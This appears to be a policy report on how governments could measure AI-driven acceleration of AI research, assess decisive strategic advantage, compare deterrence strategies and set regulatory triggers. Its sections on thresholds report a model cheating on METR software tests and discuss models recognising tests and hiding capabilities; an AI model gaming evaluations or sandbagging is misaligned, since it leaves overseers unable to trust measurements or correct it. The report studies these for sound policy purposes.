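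Both laboratories chose what to count and used AI to grade some of the results, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurements. A high figure may impress investors, but it may also bring regulation or oblige a company to adopt costly safeguards. A government therefore can't correct for bias simply by assuming that the true figure is lower.

### What outside researchers have found

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested whether AI could handle a whole research project. An AI agent was given the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public, so it could not look up the answers. The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use per paper, plus web access and computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the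 agent's papers as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had done all the engineering without human help, but its research judgement was much worse. It tested its hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours, and finished with more than half of its budget for model use unspent. It also asked AI reviewers for criticism, and over dozens of rounds they never recommended acceptance. These reviewers found many of the flaws that the human authors later found, and the agent responded mostly by adding caveats.

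Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software and found nearly all the same failures, so a quirk of one model is unlikely to explain them. Stronger models have come out since. Even so, the result fits OpenAI's evidence that people still do the planning, and it helps explain how a company can report that AI writes most of its code while people still decide what the code is for.

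Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the feedback loop already sustains itself. They measured capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. On their figures, doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to the index. They set the return to research at 1, so research effort has to double each time software efficiency doubles to keep progress from slowing. For the loop to sustain itself, each point on the index therefore has to raise research effort by roughly 15%.

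The actual productivity gain seems to be less than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have made them roughly ten times as productive.

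Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough but appears to be strengthening. Their margin of safety depends heavily on the return to research, which is the same ratio as *r* with compute counted among the inputs. If that return were 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the required gain would fall to about 8% per point, slightly less than the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. But they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and labour is only one input to research. The calculation averages over a period in which AI became much more useful towards the end.

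The conclusion also depends on a survey by the company itself. Better benchmarks would not solve this problem, because they test whether AI can do research tasks, while the model requires an estimate of how much each improvement speeds up the next. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point about current evaluations generally. It places the threshold where the speedup from each improvement outweighs the growing difficulty of research, which need not coincide with any particular level of intelligence.

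### The companies' own thresholds

Company safety frameworks set levels of AI research ability at which safeguards should become stricter. In a risk report of February 2026, Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.6 with its entry-level researchers and judged that the model could not easily automate their jobs. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that models had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

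Anthropic also tests whether AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress for a sustained period. This is closer to what a government wants to know than any comparison with a junior employee, but it is hard to measure because nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI. Anthropic has to infer the speed-up from how much more productive its staff have become. It estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or about a fortyfold gain if the observed gain was indeed fourfold.

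Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate, guessing that a gain of about fivefold in the speed of researchers' work would be enough. The two estimates differ because they make different assumptions about how much progress depends on labour and how much on compute. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed, Anthropic's estimate implies an exponent of about 0.19 and Redwood's about 0.43. The same fourfold gain would then mean that AI progress was already 30% faster under Anthropic's estimate, or 80% faster under Redwood's. A company could therefore pass or fail its own test depending on which exponent it assumes.

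The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set a higher bar for its "critical" level of self-improvement. One way for a model to reach it was to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. If "several" means four, AI would have made 20 months of progress at the 2024 pace before a model met this criterion. The framework also named an earlier sign, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists.

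### What an outside body would need to see

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside AI companies. These companies currently decide what evidence to release. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI that companies use internally or don't specify which indicators to report.

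The basic figure is the rate of software improvement, measured by how much less compute a company needs each quarter to reach a fixed level of capability. Published estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues range from 1.5-fold a year, for the main training run of small models, to tenfold, for the whole process of building a model. Outsiders have also had to guess how much compute went into models released since 2024. An inspector with the training records could narrow the range of estimates considerably and would notice if the rate began to climb.

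To judge whether a climb would continue, the inspector would also need to know how research spending divides among staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on the last. The best evidence on compute would come from randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress, but that is expensive. They suggest a cheaper method, which is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling the researchers would barely help, compute is the bottleneck and an explosion is less likely.

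Someone other than the company should also check how much of the research AI does. Human experts could grade a sample of the tasks in Anthropic's index without knowing what level Claude had assigned. Chan and colleagues want reports on the share of research contributions that AI produces, how people oversee it, and incidents involving internal systems. Anthropic already publishes some figures on oversight. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week for further automated review and passes about 50 to people. An inspector would want to read some of the flagged transcripts that aren't passed to people.

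Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. OpenAI supports legally requiring companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. Outside evaluators' access would also make conditional rules more practical, such as the thresholds for slowing automated research proposed by the Institute for Progress (IFP).

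The inspector would have to watch a company's research as a whole. In August, after OpenAI restricted work on its most capable model, Astra, the computing allocated to training experiments with models of that class fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the difference went to other models, so the total hardly changed. An inspector who monitored only Astra would have concluded that research had slowed sharply.

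## When AI could give one state a decisive advantage

Automated research could widen the gap between countries as well as companies. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to dominate the world a *decisive strategic advantage*. He thought whether one project gained such a lead would depend largely on how quickly AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this took decades, several projects would probably get there at about the same time, but if it took days, the leader would probably finish before anyone else had started.

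Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, call the belief that the first actor to build advanced AI will gain overwhelming superiority the "dominance doctrine". Applied to states, the argument has four steps:

1. One state reaches a critical AI capability before its rivals.
2. Its lead grows, or lasts long enough for the state to use it.
3. The capability brings military or economic dominance.
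4. Rivals can neither prevent this nor protect themselves in time.

Someone who finds each of the four steps plausible can still doubt the conclusion. If each step has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is 41%. At 50% each, it is 6%.

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND include a decisive advantage for one state among five hard problems that AGI would create for national security. Mitre (2025) presented the five to a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner this advantage. It might shift the balance of power more broadly as armed forces adopt it, for example by favouring those who hide over those who search. It might guide people with no expertise through building dangerous weapons, or act independently in the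 world. Finally, the race to build AGI might itself start a war.

AI could produce a wonder weapon only if the whole argument is right, but leaders' belief in the argument can be enough to cause a war. A government convinced that its rival is months from permanent supremacy has a reason to attack now, even if the rival's AI would have turned out to be far less powerful. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND crisis games in which players favoured more aggressive responses when they believed in a first-mover advantage.

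### How large the lead is and whether it would grow

In early 2026, Epoch AI found that American companies had built every model at the frontier of its Capabilities Index since 2023. Chinese models reached the same scores an average of seven months later, with gaps of 4 to 14 months. Epoch AI also found that open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run, lag the frontier by about four months in 2026. Since the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, China's current lag may be closer to four months than seven.

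These figures compare released models, and a company may be using a much stronger one internally. Still, the lead is short by historical standards. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. The American lead in AI looks more like the Soviet lead in satellites, which lasted just under four months.

A short lead could grow if AI takes over AI research. In the feedback model described earlier, suppose that a rival follows the same path as the leader seven months behind, that software efficiency has been doubling every 4.5 months, and that λ and β have the average values from published research. When the leader automates its research, its software is about three times as efficient as the rival's. About 17 months later, when the leader's progress has become ten times as fast, its software is roughly fifty times as efficient as the rival's. If instead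 λ = 0.6 and β = 0.75, progress slows despite automation, and the gap shrinks from threefold to about 2.4-fold over the same period.

Rivals also copy and steal technology. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing their models. A state that stole an automated AI researcher would nearly close the software gap overnight. It would still need chips to run copies of the system, so a lead in computing power is harder to steal than a lead in software.

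*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that the winner of the race will probably not have much of a lead, but also warns that a tiny group could control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. Both can be true if AI progresses fast enough for a few months to matter enormously, as in the fiftyfold case. If progress is closer to the slower case, a lead of a few months would matter much less.

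### From capability to power

Mitre asked the senators to imagine an AI company announcing a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers. Such a model could become a weapon fastest in cyberattacks, because nobody has to manufacture anything. His example of a wonder weapon is an AI so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses that it enables a "splendid first cyber strike".

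Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest what an indicator for this threshold could look like. The institute built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, and counted how many steps AI models completed. On a fixed token budget, the average rose from 1.7 steps for a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. With ten times the budget, Opus 4.6 averaged about 16. In April, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

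The simulated network had no defenders, and models weren't penalised for setting off alarms, so the results are weak evidence about attacks on well-guarded systems. They also cover only one side. A defence ministry would learn more from how long after the first American model a Chinese or open-weight model completed the attack, and how many weaknesses defenders had repaired in between. Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI's cybersecurity capabilities double every five months. At that rate, a rival seven months behind has a little under 40% of the leader's capability, which is a serious disadvantage but leaves it far from helpless.

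Most other kinds of military power need factories as well as ideas. A paper on international security from OpenAI describes a scenario in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. Ten years at that pace would equal a century of ordinary progress. The newest American nuclear submarines carry nuclear missiles and are useful as a deterrent only while an enemy can't find them. Before the last of these submarines had first deployed, the science would be 50 years beyond what planners could have expected by the end of their service life. But a navy would still need years to build and install thousands of better sensors, and its rivals could use that time to spread their missiles across other launchers.

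A large lead in a finished weapon can also be hard to use, as the United States found between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs. It had only about 50 by mid-1948, and they did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin that June. Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive advantage within reach during this period. It held back partly because its leaders and voters had scruples and feared what might go wrong. He doubts that a superintelligent system would share those restraints. His point is weaker if human leaders still control the system, since they would have much the same reasons to hesitate.

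Economic dominance would come more slowly. If two rival countries started with economies of the same size, and AI raised one's growth to 30% a year while the other grew at 3%, the faster-growing economy would be about ten times as large after a decade. The slower-growing country would notice the change and have years to buy, copy or steal the technology behind it.

### What a nuclear-armed rival could still do

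To dominate a nuclear power by force, an attacker has to destroy or disable nearly all of its weapons at once. Suppose the rival has 200 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker has a 13% chance of destroying them all, and on average two survive. To have a 50% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.65% chance of destroying each warhead.

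AI could change this calculation by finding a single flaw that disables the whole command system, because the failures would no longer be independent. The attacker still couldn't rehearse the strike on the real system, and would be risking its own cities on software that had worked only in tests. The essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) differ on whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities.

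Nuclear weapons protect a state's survival better than its influence. A threat of nuclear retaliation is believable against an invasion, but hardly against a rival whose companies are taking over export markets. A state could therefore lose a great deal of power without facing an attack that its arsenal would deter.

There is reasonably good evidence that the United States has a short lead in AI. Whether that lead would grow depends on quantities nobody has measured well. The claim that a lead would allow one state to dominate others has the least support.

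### Four strategies

The main strategies differ in which parts of the argument they accept, and so in what a government following them would have to observe.

| Strategy | What it assumes about the threshold | What a government would need to observe |
|---|---|---|
| State-led race | Crossing it first brings an advantage worth racing for | How far behind its rivals are |
| Threatened sabotage | Rivals can see a state approaching it in time to act | Progress inside foreign data centres |
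| AGI Rideout | It may not exist, and nobody can say where it lies | Which defences new AI capabilities are weakening |
| US-China agreement | Two states can stop short of it together | Where nearly all AI chips are and what they are doing |

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended racing to acquire AGI through a "Manhattan Project-like program" (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse). Mitre, in an interview with RAND, says that such a programme makes perfect sense if the aim is to keep the American lead, but that it might spur China to race too, which would make the world less stable. Defenders of the race can answer that China may race anyway. Mitre has a similar worry about a moratorium, which could let China or another country get ahead. Fist and colleagues, who do not propose a national project, argue that extending the lead would give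 the United States more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations.

Extra time helps only if the leader uses it to make its systems safer, and the AI Futures Project does not expect any winner to slow down on its own to do so. A state that races also needs a plan for what happens after it wins. Hastings-Woodhouse wants that plan to use a decisive advantage without violence, leave adversaries their sovereignty and avoid provoking retaliation, but she concedes that this may be impossible.

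In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Their measures would range from espionage and covert tampering with training runs to cyberattacks on power supplies and, at the extreme, physical attacks on data centres. A state has less reason to rush if it expects its project to be sabotaged just before completion.

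The threat works only if both sides know roughly where the line is. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a forum essay, argues that people will probably recognise only in hindsight when AI became decisive, which gives rivals an incentive to strike early. AI companies struggle to measure how much AI speeds up their own research, and foreign spies would have even less information. Supporters of MAIM can reply that nuclear deterrence has never needed a precise line, since states often leave it unclear what would provoke them and their opponents act cautiously as a result. But this ambiguity works best at deterring acts that a government must decide to commit, such as an invasion, whereas a dangerous AI capability might emerge from routine research without any such decision. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* therefore suggests relying on mutual restraint, assurance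 and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, reject the idea that the first state to reach AGI will inevitably dominate. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that no single surprise forces it into war. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow it. In an interview with RAND (2026), they compare the transition to shooting the rapids on an unmapped river, where surviving is a large part of the task. They model the strategy on how nuclear forces changed between the 1950s, when each superpower feared a surprise attack, and the late 1960s, when both knew their arsenals could survive one and their leaders no longer had to decide everything within minutes.

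Critics who believe in a decisive threshold will find the Rideout inadequate. If one state's AI became fifty times better within a year and a half, defences built for gradual change might fail all at once. Resilience against China also does little to protect against an American AI system that its own developers can't control. Frelinger and Mueller can answer that their measures are useful whichever course AI takes, and that a country less afraid of sudden defeat is freer to slow down later. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) also makes resilience central to a competitive strategy. The case for the Rideout is strongest if progress is uneven, because a country would then have time to repair each weakness as it appeared.

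The fourth strategy is Plan A, which *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, but the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 that delays it until 2040. Developers scale up to AI that matches top human experts, then pause while the rest of society adapts. They publish all their AI research, and the main powers keep the ability to destroy one another's computing capacity if someone breaks the agreement.

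In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026), who helped write the scenario, explains how the two countries could enforce a deal without trusting each other. They would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records and the power use of large data centres, and move them to sites where each side could audit the other. The scenario estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

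That calculation depends on a small project making slow progress. A country would need about six doublings of software efficiency to get as much from 1.5% of its chips as it now gets from all of them, which would take 27 months at one doubling every 4.5 months. A hidden project with few chips for experiments would probably improve its software more slowly than today's whole industry does, but under Plan A everyone else would publish their discoveries, which the hidden project could use. Commenters on *AI 2040* object that research can't be taken back once it is published.

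Verification is another difficulty. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI says that the technology to confirm a Chinese slowdown does not exist today. Alexander expects it to take one to two years to develop. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws on nuclear arms control to argue for doing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. Harris also calls a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. Even an agreement that inspectors could enforce might not last. Alexander acknowledges that the Iran nuclear deal barely survived two years, which is one reason the plan has an end date.

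Many critics doubt that China would sign. Some of those quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* think it would accept equality with the United States but never a deal that locked in American superiority. Alexander replies that China is behind, so an enforced tie would suit it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) offers some support with a game-theoretic model in which shared risks from AI could create conditions for cooperation. But a tie would require the United States to give up its lead. If a lead of four to seven months would never have brought dominance, the United States would lose little by giving it up. An American president who believed it would bring dominance would be giving up far more, and would agree only if persuaded that the winner could not control the AI it had built.

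## Turning an indicator into a trigger for action

All these strategies depend on someone turning a measurement into a decision. If officials wait for a startling result before discussing what it should mean, the companies and ministries affected will each have a reason to interpret it in their own favour. A trigger settles part of that argument in advance. Setting one up takes five choices:

1. What to measure
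2. Which value counts, and how far short of the dangerous level to set it
3. Who takes the measurement
4. Who decides whether a model has reached the value
5. What must happen next

AI companies made these choices before governments did, in policies they began publishing in late 2023.

### If-then commitments

In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Karnofsky calls such policies "if-then commitments", a term he credits to another paper. Each commits a developer to having safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delaying release or further development until those safeguards are ready.

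His main example is a model that can talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The "tripwire" is advice good enough to give a malicious person a substantial chance, say above 10%, of producing and releasing a weapon that causes a catastrophe. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A developer whose model can do this may offer it only in ways that reliably prevent even determined users from getting the advice. The developer must also store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both should neither release the model nor keep it, which probably means pausing development once tests show that the tripwire is near.

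In the ideal test, novices would try to build and release a weapon, some with the model's help and some without, but nobody can run such a test. Researchers can instead have volunteers work with a harmless pathogen, or have a human expert pose as the AI in a chat program to learn where advice helps most. Both methods are slow, so most tests in 2024 were sets of questions much easier than the real task. A model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may still be some way short of it. Karnofsky suggests acting when tests show that the tripwire is close, which leaves a safety buffer. Once models pass all the easy tests, a developer has to either apply the safeguards or run the slower experiments.

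People who disagree about when a capability will arrive can accept the same commitment to add safeguards when it does. Someone who expects the capability next year expects the safeguards then too, while a sceptic expects to pay for little more than testing. Karnofsky thinks the approach suits sudden catastrophes that society has to prevent, but is a poor fit for harm that builds up through many small incidents.

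By 2024 three companies had published detailed policies, covering biological and cyber capabilities among others. OpenAI rated models from "low" to "critical". It could not release a model that was still "high" after safeguards, or further develop one that was still "critical". Anthropic required stronger security and protection against misuse once a model substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, and it started with tests for biological weapons. It also promised to pause if it could not meet those standards in time. Google DeepMind defined critical levels of capability but chose safeguards case by case, so reaching a level did not trigger a predetermined response. All three companies tested their own models and interpreted the results themselves, though OpenAI and Anthropic planned to bring in outside auditors.

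### Thresholds set on risk

A capability does harm only if someone misuses it and defences fail. Suppose a model gives a novice Karnofsky's 10% chance of success. With one attempt every ten years, the chance of a successful attack would be about 1% a year. With five attempts a year, it would be about 41%. Few governments would treat these two risks alike, even though the model's capability is the same.

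In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider setting the limit on risk itself, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries do this. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries use two limits like these and require operators to reduce any risk that falls between them as far as is reasonably practicable.

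A risk threshold helps a regulator treat different dangers consistently. Without one, the regulator might unknowingly allow far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. A risk threshold also lets companies choose the cheapest safeguard that works.

The risk from an AI model is hard to estimate. Engineers have long records of component failures, while an AI company has to guess how many people would attempt an attack and how well society would defend itself. A company also has a reason to guess low if a high estimate would stop a release. Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise in which a regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then traces how a model could cause harm, works out which capability would push the risk over the limit, and tests for that capability. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to choose the acceptable level,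 since the public bears the harm.

They give training compute a smaller role, as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, but legislators have built their triggers around it.

### Training compute in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, and must update the threshold when technical progress requires it. A company whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities don't present a systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains.

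California set its figure ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than that amount and reserves the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's governor signed a law in March 2026 that closely tracks California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that it keeps the same compute figure. The other New York details in the table come from the amending bill as introduced, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

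| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models | As in California |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Not part of the compute rule | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
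| Who reviews the figure | The European Commission, which can change it | The Department of Technology, which advises the legislature every year | An office in the Department of Financial Services, which can recommend changes to the law |

None of these laws requires a pause solely because a model reaches the compute threshold. In California and New York, a large developer that reaches this threshold must publish its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards it will apply. The state can penalise a company for breaking its published framework, but the company chooses the capability thresholds in it. As a result, the compute threshold is set by law and uniform, but the capability thresholds, which matter more for safety, can differ from firm to firm.

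Legislators like compute because it is easy to observe. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a working group published in 2025, gives three reasons: established methods exist for counting it, a developer can estimate it before building the model, and whoever runs the data centre may be able to check the count. No test of capability has all three advantages, since a developer can't know how a model will score on, for example, a biology test before training it.

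Compute is a poor measure of a model's ability because the same amount can produce a more capable model every year. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that software efficiency rises between 1.5-fold and tenfold a year. After two years, a developer could therefore match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP by using between 10^23 and about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and would fall below a legal threshold still set at 10^25 FLOP.

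A model can also gain ability after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can make many attempts or reason at length. The lower figure is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, or fine-tune an existing model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). California and New York count fine-tuning towards the total, but adding 1% rarely moves a model across the threshold.

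Compute still has some use as a filter despite these problems. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some paperwork and perhaps appeal. Missing a dangerous model is much worse, and cheaper training and heavier use of compute after training both lead to that error. The EU's power to designate models below the threshold partly remedies this, provided the Commission has another way to notice them.

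### How early to set the value

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, shows how much a safety margin depends on forecasts. Suppose a government wants a policy in place before AI can complete software tasks that take a person a working month, or about 167 hours. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. The number of doublings still to go was

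log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8

METR's data give different doubling times depending on where the trend starts. The last column of the table shows where the earlier formula places the trigger if the lead time is one year.

| Trend since | Doubling time | Time from 12 to 167 hours | Date reached | Trigger for one year's warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 338 days | About January 2027 | 10 hours |
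| 2023 | 131 days | 498 days | About June 2027 | 24 hours |
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 746 days | About February 2028 | 46 hours |

If the fastest trend is right, the government should have acted at 10 hours, which Opus 4.6 had already passed. If it chooses 10 hours and the slowest trend turns out to be right, its preparations will be ready about 14 months early. If it chooses 46 hours and the fastest trend is right, it will have about five and a half months to prepare instead of a year. Acting early does little harm when the preparations stay useful, as trained staff and a tested plan do. A rule that stops firms from selling a product does more harm if it comes too soon, so the same government might sensibly use 10 hours for staff and planning and 24 hours or more for the rule.

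Testers also have to be able to measure the trigger value. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite at the time would take a person 16 hours or more. Triggers at 24 or 46 hours would have been beyond that suite's reliable range. METR's newer suite contains longer tasks, but switching suites can change a model's result even if the model hasn't changed, so a rule should specify the suite version.

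### When testers get three readings for one model

A government might set a trigger at a time horizon of 40 hours, one working week. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model tried to cheat on some tasks, and METR got three very different horizons depending on how it scored those attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Above 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
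| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

METR considers none of these measurements robust. Each scoring method has some merit. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for judging whether the model can do the work honestly. It is less reassuring for judging whether the model is dangerous, because a model that finds unauthorised ways round an obstacle has shown an ability that would worry a security agency. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removes the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide.

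A company that wanted to release the model would cite 11.3 hours, and a critic would cite 71. The government could prevent this dispute by specifying in advance the scoring method and whether the central estimate or the upper end of the interval counts. Under METR's standard method, the central estimate is well below the trigger, while the upper end just reaches it. But a carefully written rule would not have made the measurement reliable. METR relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. A rule has to give someone the authority to make that kind of judgement when the main indicator fails.

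### Acting on a warning that may be false

Suppose officials think there is a 5% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. Their test detects the capability 90% of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm for 10% of harmless models. Among 1,000 such models, 50 are dangerous and 45 of those set off the alarm, but so do 95 of the 950 harmless ones. The chance that an alarm is genuine is therefore

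45 / (45 + 95) ≈ 32%

Two out of three alarms are false, although the test is fairly good. If acting on an alarm would prevent the whole loss, it is worthwhile whenever it costs less than 32% of that loss. To avert a loss of $10 billion, a government could justify spending up to $3.2 billion after an alarm, compared with $500 million before the test. If the test raised no alarm, the remaining risk would be about 0.6%, which would justify spending only $58 million.

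A test that raises no alarm is much less reassuring if models can recognise the test and hide what they can do. If the detection rate fell to 50%, the remaining risk after such a result would be about 2.8%, almost five times as high. An alarm would also be less reliable, with only a 21% chance of being genuine.

A second test can reduce false alarms. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first test's, two alarms in a row raise the chance of real danger to 81%. The government could respond to the first alarm with a mild measure, such as a short delay for more testing, and keep burdensome restrictions for the second. However, a larger share of dangerous models would escape the restrictions, because 19% of them would pass at least one of the tests. The two tests' errors may well not be independent, since both could fail to draw out the same hidden ability.

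### Two tests of company commitments

In September 2026 OpenAI rated its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, "critical" in cybersecurity, the most serious level on the company's own scale. It was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating. OpenAI restricted access to the model's most powerful cyber capabilities and released the rest. The company thus accepted limits on selling its own product, which is some evidence that a voluntary trigger can work.

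A "critical" rating now has milder consequences than it did under OpenAI's original framework, which barred further development of any model that was still critical after safeguards. Under the revised framework, the company can argue that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk enough for development to continue. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the safeguards improved or the standard loosened, because OpenAI wrote the rule, applied it and judged the result.

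Anthropic's commitment fared worse. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Karnofsky had warned in 2024 that voluntary commitments could not be expected to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long. He suggested that early commitments include an escape clause for when a less careful rival was close to building a more capable model. Others can then judge from the start how far to rely on the promise, rather than see it changed just as it becomes expensive to keep.

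California's law wouldn't prevent such a change. A large developer may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Publication exposes the company to criticism, but the state has no say in whether the new threshold is high enough.

### Automatic trip wires or scheduled reassessment

Some researchers doubt that governments should tie actions to indicators at all. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review RAND published in April 2026, warns against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. (Language models wrote most of the first draft under the direction of the human researchers, who checked and revised it.) AI systems have passed professional examinations and reached the top of benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single milestone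 changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues say this is partly because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their importance when AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

They would rather have governments track several indicators, each chosen because it bears on a question that divides forecasters.

| Domain | What to watch | What it would help to settle |
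|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Scores on reasoning tests designed to defeat memorisation | Whether current methods can produce genuine reasoning |
| Automation of AI research | Share of research and engineering tasks that AI largely does, and its part in new research directions | Whether AI could speed up its own development |
| Economic usefulness | Productivity gains, depth of adoption, national productivity figures | How long the economy takes to absorb a new capability |
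| Compute investment | Cost of training runs, and whether more compute still brings more capability | Whether scaling up is running into diminishing returns |
| Sensitive capabilities | Results on cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous operations | Whether models can carry out dangerous tasks as well as describe them |

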